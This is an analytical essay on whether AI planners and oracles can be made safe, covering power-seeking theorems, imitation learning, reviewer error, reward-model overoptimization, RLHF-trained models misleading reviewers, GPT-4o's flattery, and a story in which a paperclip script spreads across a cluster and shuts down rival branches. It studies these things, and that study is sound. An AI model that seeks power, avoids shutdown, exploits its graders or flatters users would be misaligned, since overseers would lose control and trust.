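In the third row, harmless plans are rare by about 10 bits, and the planner favours them by about 17. The difference of about 7 bits gives odds of 100 to 1 in favour of a harmless plan. The first column alone isn't enough to work out the last. Bensinger's argument gives a reason to think the values in the first column are small, but a conclusion about what planners produce also requires a separate argument about the planners.

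Whether 99% is good enough depends on what happens in the other 1% of cases. If a bad plan leads to a failed drug trial, people can learn what went wrong and try something else. But a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. In Russell's scenario, someone dies of cancer every 3.5 seconds, which is about nine million deaths a year. So a cure with a 1% chance of killing everyone would cause more deaths on average than waiting for a safe one, unless the wait was longer than about nine years. This doesn't count the people who would have been born later.

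The risk also grows with the number of such plans someone carries out. To cut the risk of a single plan to one in a million, the planner would have to favour harmless plans by about a billion to one, or 30 bits. Nobody could measure that preference by counting disasters, because at most one could ever happen.

### Planners that imitate people

Such a preference could come from imitation. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter consider an advanced system that predicts what a human would do and then does it. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell from a person. Since training pushes the system towards being indistinguishable from people, they put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks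 it would act this way.

Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments to the contrary. One is that "do this as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "do this as a human would", so an imitator that looks for simple explanations might learn the first and begin by taking over the world to make sure of its results. They reply that the explanation has to fit all the training examples. Even when people work as carefully as they can, such as by agonising for hours over the wording of a paper, they do nothing like taking over the world first. An imitator capable of taking over the world would also be able to notice that difference.

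Bensinger objects to imitation because a system can predict people without resembling them, just as a person can model clouds without being one. This objection is not among the six. If imitators ever become able to build a brain emulation, Bensinger expects most of the successful ones to be complex, alien optimisers that happen to be good at imitation, rather than humans with a few errors.

This could be true of a system's internal workings without affecting its plans. If its output matches what people would write, harmful plans will be as common in that output as they are among the plans people write. But no human has written a working plan for fast brain emulation, so the system has no human plan to match. Cohen and Hutter rely on the same limit when they discuss a system that imitates someone writing a story about an AI takeover. That writer doesn't know how to take over the world, so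 an accurate imitation won't contain a plan that works. Likewise, an accurate imitation of a neuroscientist won't contain a method that neuroscientists couldn't devise.

An imitator could still be very useful by doing human work faster and in many copies at once. But the argument weakens as developers push a system past what people can do, especially if they use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Developers of the leading models now use reinforcement learning alongside imitation. Cohen and Hutter themselves say that some kinds of AI are worth worrying about, and that a reinforcement learner selects actions for reward even when it could work out what people want. Their argument also covers only extinction. An accurate imitator would still copy human carelessness, including that of the one inventor in 100 who would publish the garage fusion design.

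### Where danger begins

To find how hard a task has to be before Wentworth's argument applies, Ngo replaces the cancer cure with other tasks, from playing chess to founding a company to taking over the galaxy. The argument fails for chess even though chess is hard for humans, so difficulty for humans can't be enough to make it apply.

Several commenters explained that a chess engine produces only harmless plans because it searches only legal moves. One commenter imagined an oracle with wider scope, whose plan is for the player to ask the grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid. The grandmaster realises that the player knows about an affair and tries to lose as gracefully as possible. The goal is still to win at chess, but this plan uses blackmail because the oracle's scope includes the grandmaster as well as the board. Ngo agreed that a system with more freedom to pursue goals would win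 more reliably, but argued that playing very well doesn't require that freedom, so training a system to play very well needn't produce a system that has it.

Another suggestion was that danger depends both on how hard a task is and on how much it involves the outside world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but needs little contact with the world, while running a company is hard and needs a lot. Ngo thought this made sense, but asked why the danger should start at that level of difficulty and not at half or ten times that level. One answer was that an algorithm might make a billion dollars by trading shares, but a company that sells a real product in a crowded industry has to outwit its competitors, and an AI that can do this is close to realising that it could outwit people in general. This explains why the ability to outwit people might appear around that level of difficulty, but doesn't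 establish that a system with the ability would use it.

Ngo hopes that an AI might do groundbreaking science while it is still comparatively bad at taking over the world. Humans developed the other way round. They took over the planet without first proving the Riemann hypothesis, because evolution shaped them more for building civilisations than for mathematics. Ngo expects this reasoning to fail eventually, once systems can easily take over even though it isn't what they are best at. It is also unclear whether curing cancer would require a system capable enough to be dangerous. Soares, who is generally pessimistic about oracles, thought an enormous amount of fast trial and error might be enough to cure it.

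### How rare can good plans be?

Another commenter on the dialogue doubted that the rarity of good plans matters much. The commenter argued that anyone who can tell good plans from bad can use an optimiser to search for the good ones, whether they make up 1% of plans or 0.00000001%. Finding a one-in-100 plan takes about 7 bits and finding a one-in-ten-billion plan takes about 33, and the commenter saw no fundamental difference between those numbers.

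A second commenter asked how this would work if judging a plan takes ten hours of hard thought, and estimated that the reviewer would need about 100,000 years to find the first good one. That estimate assumes that one plan in 100 million is good. If one in ten billion is good, the search would take more than 11 million years. The first commenter replied that nobody would search this way. A reviewer can say which of two bad plans is better, or which part of a plan is wrong. Developers can then train a model to imitate those judgements and use the model to guide the search. A simulated robot might never have done a complete backflip by chance, but researchers had taught one to do it by asking people which of two attempts looked more like a backflip.

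Opening a safe with a six-digit code can take a million attempts, but it takes at most 60 if the dial clicks at each correct digit, because the owner can find one digit at a time. The second commenter's objection is, in effect, that a partly correct plan may give no such signal. A Go program that beats an expert one game in 100,000 is only about 17 bits from a win, but nobody can turn it into a strong player by keeping the games it wins by luck. It is easy to tell whether a self-driving car has crashed, but much harder to build one that never does. Some functions also scramble their input so thoroughly that the output gives no sign when a guess is nearly right.

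The first commenter then agreed that 33 bits was far too optimistic, and gave a 50% range of 1,000 to 100,000. At 1,000 bits, only about one plan in 10³⁰¹ is good, so random sampling won't find one and the search depends on feedback. The commenter still thought it unlikely that a method could supply the first 100 bits and then meet a fundamental obstacle, rather than just need far more resources. Neither commenter tested this on real plans, so the range is one person's guess.

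A reviewer's mistakes matter more as good plans get rarer. Suppose a reviewer mistakenly approves one harmful plan in a million. With 100 harmful plans for every good one, 10,000 good plans get through for each harmful one. With 10⁵⁰ harmful plans for every good one, 10⁴⁴ harmful plans get through for each good one. Double-checking helps, but the commenter who gave these figures pointed out that successive checks aren't independent. Two reviewers with the same training may miss the same thing. Guided search has a further weakness because it finds plans that the reviewer rates highly, which may not be the good ones.

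### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The claim that power helps with most goals also has a mathematical version. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) models an agent that moves between a fixed set of states and collects a reward in each. It defines a state's power as roughly how well the agent can expect to do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have.

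In a simple example, an agent can either shut down for good or carry on and then settle permanently in room A or room B. Its reward depends only on which of these three outcomes it reaches. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the outcomes.

| Reward for off | Reward for A | Reward for B | Where the agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | A |
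| 1 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | B |

The agent avoids shutdown in four cases out of six only because two of the three places lie that way. With 999 rooms, it would avoid shutdown in 999 cases out of 1,000. The theorem generalises this to cases where one move leads to a region whose options include a copy of everything available after another move, and the agent can't reach either region by any other route. However someone assigns the rewards, at least as many ways of shuffling them among the states make the first move best as make the second best. A commenter on the cancer dialogue added that the effect is far stronger when rewards depend on the whole history. Ten two-way choices give 1,024 histories, while shutting down gives one.

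Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to agents that don't choose perfectly in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022). They showed that many ways of making decisions lead to a similar tendency, as long as changing some setting, such as the goal, can redirect the agent towards different outcomes.

These theorems do not show that most plans for brain emulation are harmful. They average over many goals, while Bensinger fixes one goal and averages over the plans for reaching it. They also concern keeping options open rather than harming anyone. Turner and colleagues suggested that optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but as Thorstad points out, they offered this as a conjecture, without much argument.

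Thorstad's best objection is an example called Dreamland, which replaces the single off state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. With ten such states and two rooms, the same counting method implies that the agent goes to Dreamland in ten cases out of twelve. Perhaps most agents would, in which case developers have an easy way to make them harmless. But a sensible agent might see that counting sheep in ten slightly different ways is much like being off, in which case the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour. Any claim about most plans has the same problem, because someone has to decide whether two similar plans count as one or two.

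Thorstad also doubts that counting shuffled rewards shows how an agent could easily have turned out. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her, and most ways of shuffling the values of those outcomes favour a crime. But it isn't luck that Thorstad would help her, because his upbringing and capacity to learn made him likely to value helping. In the earlier table's terms, the crimes are numerous and the planner's preference against them is strong. Whether AI training produces a preference that strong is an empirical question, and Thorstad's evidence for optimism is thin. He put Russell's plan for spreading tumours to GPT-4o, which refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model can recognise a horrible plan when someone describes it, which is easier than avoiding one in a long search.

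An agent that wants some power also need not want all of it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow asked what follows if an agent's desires are random. According to Thorstad, Gallow found that such an agent has some tendency to keep its options open, but this need not mean disempowering humans, which might even reduce its options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow also warned that some definitions of power make the thesis trivial. For example, power is obviously useful if it means the ability to pursue one's ends at no cost.

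Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the idea using a definition of power that doesn't depend on the agent's goals. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. Tarsney proves that if one position offers everything another does and something extra, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first position. If the first position widens the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it.

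But most real choices give an agent some options and remove others, and Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent will probably choose. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally prefers the first position, where it is certain to be satisfied, to the second, where its chance is 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing something about the agent's goals.

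One agent can have power without reducing another's. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would go along with any suggestion, so each of them has complete power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

A more recent attempt, *The Veto Variable* (2026), argues that human override makes it harder for an AI to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. It tries to avoid Gallow's criticism by not averaging over goals. It still concedes to him that showing an AI has an incentive, without showing how strong the incentive is, doesn't predict what the AI will do.

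An agent's incentive to take over depends largely on its chance of succeeding. Tarsney thinks the theory predicts most about agents that could get near-absolute power, which would tempt almost any of them unless they already expected to do well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. It may predict very little about agents with many rivals of similar strength. A commenter on Bensinger's post raised a similar objection about plans, arguing that an AI that doubts it can overpower humanity will look for resources elsewhere. Suppose a plan for brain emulation has a 90% chance of working if it leaves people alone and a 99% chance if it first succeeds in taking control of the world, but a failed takeover ends the project. Attempting the takeover improves the plan's overall chance only if the takeover is more than about 91% likely to succeed (0.90 / 0.99). Below that, even a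 planner that cares about nothing except the emulation does better by leaving people alone.

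## What happens to a plan when it is chosen for looking good?

A planner that has no reason to take over can still hand people a bad plan if it searches for whatever they will approve. In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of *Thinking inside the box*, illustrated this with an evil AI locked up as an oracle. People ask it to design future worlds and the steps that would bring each one about. They inspect a world, and if they approve it, the steps are certain to produce it. The AI has to follow this procedure honestly, so it can only choose which worlds to offer. It offers a *siren world*, which looks irresistibly attractive to the people inspecting it but hides horrors where they won't look. This can work because a whole future is far more complicated than any set of checks people could apply to it.

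Armstrong then removed the evil AI from the thought experiment. A siren world could still be among the possible worlds, and a search for the one that inspectors like best may find it even if nobody designed it. Armstrong allowed that siren worlds might be much rarer than good ones, since they need both the horrors and the machinery to hide them. But he also worried about *marketing worlds*, which look as good as possible to the inspector but needn't hide any deliberate evil. A world of human-like puppets who constantly announced that they were happy would beat a really good world, where people wouldn't do this, on any check that looks for signs of happiness. Extra checks may make such worlds rarer, but the search will then favour worlds that pass those checks too.

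How much this matters depends on how many worlds the search covers. Suppose one plan in a million is a siren that outscores every honest plan. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans then gives a 0.1% chance of getting a siren, and picking from a million gives a 63% chance. A smaller search is less likely to pick a siren, but Armstrong guessed that it would take at least a trillion random worlds to find good ones.

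### The best of a thousand

A reviewer's ordinary mistakes have a milder effect of the same kind. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. Even if someone's estimates are right on average, the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than estimated, because choosing the highest estimate favours options that were overestimated as well as options that are good.

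Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, goes through their simplest example. Three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever chooses it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With ten options the figure is 1.54. The general proof is short. Let c be the option with the highest estimate and b the one that is truly best, and write e for an estimate and v for a true value. Then

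e(c) − v(c) ≥ e(c) − v(b) ≥ e(b) − v(b).

The first step holds because b is worth at least as much as c, and the second holds because c has the highest estimate. The last difference averages zero, so the first difference averages at least zero.

The disappointment shrinks when the options differ a lot. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the disappointment averages 0.54, and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are −3, 0 and 3, it averages only 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of an error in their original simulation, which had made the disappointment look much smaller.

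Suppose a planner writes 1,000 plans, and the plans' true values and the reviewer's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A plan's score is its true value plus the error, so scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the best-scoring plan scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.58. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that, in this kind of model, the average fraction of a score that is true value equals the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the scores. Here that fraction is one half, so the plan is worth about 2.29. The other rows repeat the calculation for better and worse reviewers.

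| Standard deviation of the reviewer's errors | Score of the best-scoring of 1,000 plans | Its true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 0.5 | 3.62 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 3 | 10.25 | 1.03 |

With a worse reviewer, the winning plan looks more impressive but is worth less. This happens whether one program writes all 1,000 plans or 1,000 workers write one each.

In every row, the winner is still better than a plan picked at random, which is worth 0 on average, and choosing the highest score is the best the reviewer can do. The curse does damage when the reviewer compares the score with something outside the search. If carrying out any of these plans has a downside of 3 on the same scale, a reviewer with errors of 1 who treats the score of 4.58 as the plan's true value will go ahead and lose about 0.7 on average.

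Smith and Winkler remedy this by combining each estimate with what one would have expected beforehand, which in the third row means halving every score. Ben-Haim worries about where those prior expectations come from. A drug company can look up how its earlier candidates turned out, but nobody has a record of past plans for transforming the world.

### When a few errors are enormous

Halving the score works because normal errors are rarely very large. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied errors that are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme ones are much more common than in a normal distribution. In one of their models, someone accepts any plan that scores above a threshold and then keeps raising the threshold. If the errors are independent of true value and their tails are sufficiently heavier than those of the true values, the average true value of the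 accepted plans falls back towards the average for all plans. If the errors have light enough tails, and there is no upper limit on how good a plan can be, the average true value of the accepted plans rises without limit. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

When errors are heavy-tailed, a plan with an enormous score most likely got it from a single enormous error, so the score is almost no evidence of how good the plan is. Suppose, for example, that a reviewer overrates every plan by at least 1, which doesn't affect the ranking, and that the chance of overrating a plan by more than x is 1/x³. These errors have a standard deviation of about 0.87, so they vary slightly less than the normal errors in the table's third row. The next table compares the two reviewers by the average true value of the plans that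 make the cut, with true values normally distributed as before.

| Plans accepted | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 10 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Top 1 in 100 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Top 1 in a million | 3.5 | 0.03 |

The two reviewers would seem about equally good if a test asked them to pick the best tenth of a batch. When they must pick one plan in a million, which is about 20 bits of selection, one reviewer chooses excellent plans while the other does barely better than chance.

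Even so, the second reviewer ends up with an average plan, not a terrible one. This kind of selection leads to disaster only if the average plan is already harmful, as Bensinger believes of plans for very ambitious goals, or if the reviewer's errors tend to favour harmful plans. Siren worlds exploit such errors, because the features that earn them high scores also hide the harm. Errors that depend on a plan's true value can also spoil the result, even if they aren't heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues mention a reviewer who judges very good and very bad plans perfectly but makes normally distributed errors about middling ones. If those errors vary more than the true values do, the highest scores go to middling plans that the reviewer has overrated, so the chosen plan will be middling no matter how extensive the search is.

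### Experiments with a stand-in for the reviewer

Developers run into this problem when they train language models on human feedback, using the method that taught the simulated robot to do a backflip. A *reward model* learns to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Its predictions are imperfect, and training selects for whatever it scores highly.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they used the smaller models to select answers, either by reinforcement learning or by generating many answers to the same prompt and keeping the highest-scoring one.

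The true score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. When the researchers kept the best of n answers, the true score followed the formula d(α − βd), where d measures how far selection moves the answers away from what the language model would ordinarily write, and α and β depend on the reward model. They chose the formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. According to the formula, if the true score peaks at the best of 100 answers, it returns to its starting value at the best of about 5 million. Larger reward models trained on more comparisons held up better.

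Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because with them the true score would keep rising, as in the first table. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mostly to answers unlike any the reward model had learned from. For example, if longer answers were better in all its training examples, it may keep rewarding length after length stops helping. Heavy tails could also have explained the fall, but when Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They concluded that the errors probably depend on true value, so that whatever pushes the score up also makes the answer worse.

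These experiments tested chatbot answers, not plans, and used a model in place of human judges. Gao and colleagues also warned that their language models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the formula might fail for models that were. Still, it is mildly reassuring that a language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the reward model's errors no more than one with 1.2 billion, so within that narrow range a more capable model's answers were no harder to review.

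*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a formula of this kind also fits training methods that have no separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much selection is useful with a given amount of feedback, using a larger stand-in with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The improvement grew roughly with the square root of either the amount of selection or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. Once the amount of selection exceeds that logarithm, selecting harder gains nothing and may do harm unless the reward model learns more about what people want. That would take far more comparisons, roughly a trillion to double an improvement based on 1,000.

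Their theorem limits the good that selection can do but doesn't predict disaster. They also describe a similar 2026 model by Marklund and co-authors, in which the result is very probably catastrophic when an agent optimises an objective over a large enough range of outcomes.

### Selecting for human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well real people judge model outputs. One language model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. For each task, reviewers judged whether the outputs for 250 questions were correct, with three minutes for each story answer and ten for each program. They judged outputs from before and after the models were trained on a reward meant to reflect human approval.

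After the models were trained, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. Reviewers had become worse at catching mistakes, approving 48% of the wrong programs, up from 30% before the training. For wrong answers about the stories, approval rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test a reviewer thought to write. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. Models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often.

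However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. During training, the program cut each story so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained, and it gave the reward model none of the story. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not check its answers, so training could improve little except how convincing the arguments sounded. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two reward models, with full stories and a newer language model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human study, and cut-off text affected the programming task less.

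The experiment is poor evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead, but it fairly illustrates what happens when a reviewer can't check the facts. In the terms of the first table, the score was almost entirely error, so selecting for high scores mostly selected for error. Someone reviewing a plan for something nobody has done before may be in much the same position as a reward model that hasn't seen the story.

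Selection for approval has also gone wrong in a real product. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering. When a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, it replied, "That's incredibly powerful." *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that preference data can reinforce such behaviour if it gives too much weight to support or confidence and too little to accuracy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out conditions under which a bias in the preference data passes into the reward and then into the model's behaviour. Chandna and colleagues accept that this has happened, but attribute it to training on feedback from users rather than from the paid reviewers used in standard methods. Such training could produce flattery even if no user wanted it, as long as each preferred the kinder of two replies.

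### Must a planner look for the highest score?

Alex Turner, who had worked on the power-seeking theorems, objected in 2022 to having one system propose plans and another grade them. If the proposer's only goal is a high grade, it will actively look for the grader's mistakes. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader able to withstand a proposer of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader was somewhat smarter. But he thought this was a reason to build a different kind of planner, not to give up on planners in general.

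Turner compared two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, and so has a reason to fool her, while the other cares about working hard. When the second child's friends start talking about a video game before class, he foresees that he will daydream about it during mathematics, so he makes an excuse to leave. He plans ahead and compares options, but he doesn't search all possible plans for the one that he or his mother would rate highest. He would want to avoid a plan that would trick him into thinking he was working hard. Turner thought an AI could be like this child, and that such a child's values needn't be perfect, because he isn't trying to exploit their flaws.

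Rohin Shah replied that Turner had compared a flawed grader with a child who somehow already had the right values. Someone has to instil those values, and might instead produce a child who values challenging work, enrols in ever harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, if developers want diamonds but accidentally reward an AI for making pictures of diamonds, it may come to value the pictures and pursue them with all its ability. Shah also doubted that choosing between only two or three plans makes a planner safe, since something must have selected those few from all the others. A grader doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the planner can't exploit its remaining errors.

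Another commenter thought that if a system can't copy what people already do and can't learn a task by repeated trial and error, it has to search for plans that score well on some learned estimate of what is good. Planning how to transform the world is probably a task of this kind.

Turner is right that a planner which avoids the reviewer's mistakes is safer than one which searches for them, and the earlier figures suggest how much this could help. Suppose a planner's plans are already worth 2.29 on average, and a reviewer with errors of 1 picks the best-looking of three. The chosen plan will be worth about 2.9 and will look only 0.6 better than it is, whereas the best-looking of 1,000 ordinary plans looked 2.3 better than it was. But the planner must have become that good somehow, and if its trainers rewarded plans for looking good, their mistakes are now built into every plan it writes.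 A reviewer who makes the same mistakes won't notice. Shah's reply is strongest here, because it applies to any planner that learns from people's judgements.

In the example with 1,000 plans, the reviewer can't discover that the winner is worth only half its score by rereading it in the same way, because that way of reading produced the score. The flaw is in the plan itself, since a first attempt that happened to score 4.58 would also really be worth about 2.29. But fewer than one first attempt in 1,000 would score that high, so reviewers regularly see such plans only when there is strong selection. An honest observer who watched the planner write the plans, score them and keep the best would approve of each step. To correct the score, the reviewer would need to know how much the plans in the search varied in true value and how large the reviewer's own mistakes tend to be, and the plan includes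 neither.

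## Must a plan for a large change contain a decision-maker of its own?

A plan can also leave most of its steps unwritten. Someone who sets out to build a moon base doesn't know what will go wrong, so the plan has to provide for surprises somehow. In a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Soares argued that a plan for a complicated world usually does this by including something that makes decisions later. If so, a reviewer who reads the plan won't learn most of what will happen.

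### Too many branches

Soares's example is a reasoner that does biology experiments. A reasoner here is anything that thinks about what it observes and decides what to do next. Without one, the planner would have to write down in advance how to respond to every possible result. Such a plan is a *contingency tree*, which branches at each step according to what people observe. With ten possible observations at each of twenty steps, the tree has 10²⁰ branches. A machine that wrote a billion branches a second would need about 3,200 years to finish, although whoever carries out the plan follows only one branch.

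Soares thought time would be a problem even with unlimited memory. When a result surprises scientists, they often have to rethink what is going on. A planner writing the complete tree would have to do that for every possible result, including results that would require a different physics. A reasoner has to do it only for the results it gets. Soares described reasoners as a way of compressing plans, because an instruction to "do some science and digest the actual results" can replace the whole tree.

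But a short rule can sometimes cover a very large tree. Suppose the plan is to test 1,000 compounds on tumour cells and keep the ones that kill the cells. Each test can succeed or fail, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of results, or about 10³⁰¹. One sentence covers them all, because the right response to each result doesn't depend on the others. Soares allowed for something similar when he said that fast trial and error might be enough to cure cancer. A plan can do without a reasoner if a short rule, fixed in advance, gives a good enough response to whatever happens. Such a rule is much harder to write when nobody knows beforehand what the observations will mean. Soares knew of no pivotal act that looked as easy as curing cancer.

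### Four answers from an oracle

Soares concluded that someone who asks an oracle for a plan of this difficulty can get only four kinds of output:

- The oracle finds no plan.
- It runs out of memory and time.
- It gives a plan that involves running a reasoner as events unfold.
- It asks for observations as they come in, and gives one action at a time, which people by default won't understand.

An oracle that finds nothing or runs out of time is useless. If the plan runs a reasoner, the outcome depends on what that reasoner is trying to do, so people have to make the reasoner safe as well as the oracle. If the oracle gives one action at a time, it chooses actions in response to events, as an agent does, and people carry them out. Soares thought that calling it an oracle would then only make people feel safer than they were. People choose an oracle to avoid worrying about an AI's aims, but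 in both useful cases they still have to worry about them.

Training the oracle to give only reasonable-looking plans would not solve this. Suppose a plan is to start a certain program, give it a laboratory and follow its instructions. A reviewer may find nothing wrong with the plan's wording, because the danger is in the program.

Soares also asked where such a program would come from. If the oracle specified a simple, clean design for a mind, with objectives that anyone could read, one would have to explain why people weren't already building minds that way, how the oracle had solved problems that they couldn't, and why they should believe its solution was correct. He also expected AIs that understand minds this well to arrive later than AIs that can do enormous damage. He thought it more likely that developers would already have a capable but messy system, which had learned from many toy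 environments, and would let the oracle's plans use it. Nobody could easily identify that system's goals or separate them from the rest of it. One commenter suggested that a moderately capable, messy AI might still find a clean design if the problem was only slightly too hard for a small group of people, but admitted to believing this less after writing it down.

Soares didn't discuss plans in which the reasoner is a person. A plan might describe a new scientific instrument and leave scientists to decide what to do with it. The later decisions would then depend on the scientists' aims, which are at least familiar. This works if the planner can provide whatever people can't do themselves at the start, such as the design of the instrument. If every later decision also takes more than human skill, the scientists will have to keep going back to the oracle, which is Soares's fourth case.

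### Can a chess plan fit in a book?

Soares gave the example of a chess program, which can't tell a player at the start of the game which moves to make because there are too many possible replies. Someone has to run it again after each move. Other commenters tested this claim by asking whether a superintelligence could write a book that would let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, the world champion at the time.

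One suggestion was to steer the game into a line where each of Carlsen's replies was nearly forced, so that the book would need few branches. A commenter tried this with a known opening, with the beginner playing White, using records of how often players had chosen each reply.

| White's move | Black's expected reply | How often Black gives that reply | Chance that the game is still following the book |
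|---|---|---|---|
| d4 | Nf6 | 73% | 73% |
| c4 | e6 | 72% | 53% |
| Nc3 | Bb4 | 83% | 44% |
| a3 | Bxc3+ | 100% | 44% |
| bxc3 | c5 | 55% | 24% |
| f3 | d5 | 85% | 20% |

The first two percentages come from Carlsen's own games and the others from all the games in an online database. After six moves, the game is still following the book only about 20% of the time, and White isn't winning. To give the beginner better than even odds, the book would have to cover at least another 30% of games and lead to a win in all of them. A line can also fail because it is long. If each reply is 98% predictable, a forty-move line goes as expected only about 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰).

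The commenter made generous assumptions, such as that a beginner could remember 1,000 moves perfectly and that Carlsen would suspect nothing. If he did suspect something, he could play one unusual move to reach a position the book didn't cover. A superintelligence could look for more predictable lines, but chess players already search for short, forced wins, and the commenter doubted that many remained undiscovered. The person who had suggested forcing lines agreed that they wouldn't work.

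A book of good principles might do better. Existing advice, such as capturing towards the centre and not advancing the pawns around one's own king, covers a vast number of positions in a few words. The same person imagined a book that introduced a hundred new concepts, each as useful as "pressure", which helps players see that a king will be in trouble long before they can calculate how. A sceptic replied that a beginner would still calculate slowly and overlook captures, and that even chess programs become much weaker when they have less time to search. The sceptic dropped this objection after hearing about research on "machine teaching", which suggests that carefully chosen material can make learning much faster. Nobody knows how good the best possible chess book would be, and the commenters who thought it might be very good still doubted that its principles alone would be enough to beat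 Carlsen.

Soares then accepted that chess plans might compress well without a full reasoner, and that he had oversimplified. His main point was that an AI isn't safe just because it only generates plans. People still have to ask how the plan became so short, what kind of thinking carrying it out requires, and why that thinking would lead to good results. He encouraged people to look for a pivotal act that would need only shallow reactions to events, though he hadn't found one.

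The answers to his questions can be reassuring. A reviewer can read every rule in a book of chess principles. The plan "Buy a chess program and play the moves it recommends" is much shorter and would beat Carlsen, but it relies on a decision-maker with an aim, whose moves the reviewer couldn't predict or fully understand. The reviewer doesn't need to, because the program can choose only legal chess moves. A decision-maker inside a plan is much more worrying when nobody can check its aim and it can take a wide range of actions.

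### The paperclip script

A planner may also include a decision-maker in its plan just because doing so is convenient. This happens in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac's story about a text predictor asked for paperclips. The model has no memory, and each time it runs it can do only about as much thinking as a person does in ten seconds. It first suggests buying the paperclips online. When the user asks for a better way, it responds with a few lines of code. This script queries the model for a list of ideas, queries it again for code to carry out each one, and runs whatever code comes back. Every query includes a note that the query is part of a script to get the most paperclips by tomorrow.

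The user decides not to run the script, but Veedrac describes what might have happened. It might have crashed, sent thousands of emails, or placed a dozen orders. In another possible outcome, one copy of the model responds to poor coordination between the copies by suggesting that they measure the remaining time and tell later copies. Another copy rewrites the original script to do this, and later copies improve it, until a deep tree of programs is running on every machine in the local cluster. One branch starts saving its results in a database, becomes much better organised than the others, and shuts them down. The model never becomes smarter, and nobody trained it to do any of this.

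The beginning of the story is easy to believe, because the script is short and a model trained on a lot of code could plausibly write it. The script pursues a goal even if the model has none, because every query includes the goal and the loop acts on the answers. People might well run it. A commenter pointed to a project that already let people control a computer's command line in plain English through GPT-3. But this script would probably have failed, because the model has to guess the name of the command that runs it and gets it wrong. The printed script also contains a misspelled variable, so each request for code would leave out the idea the code was supposed to implement.

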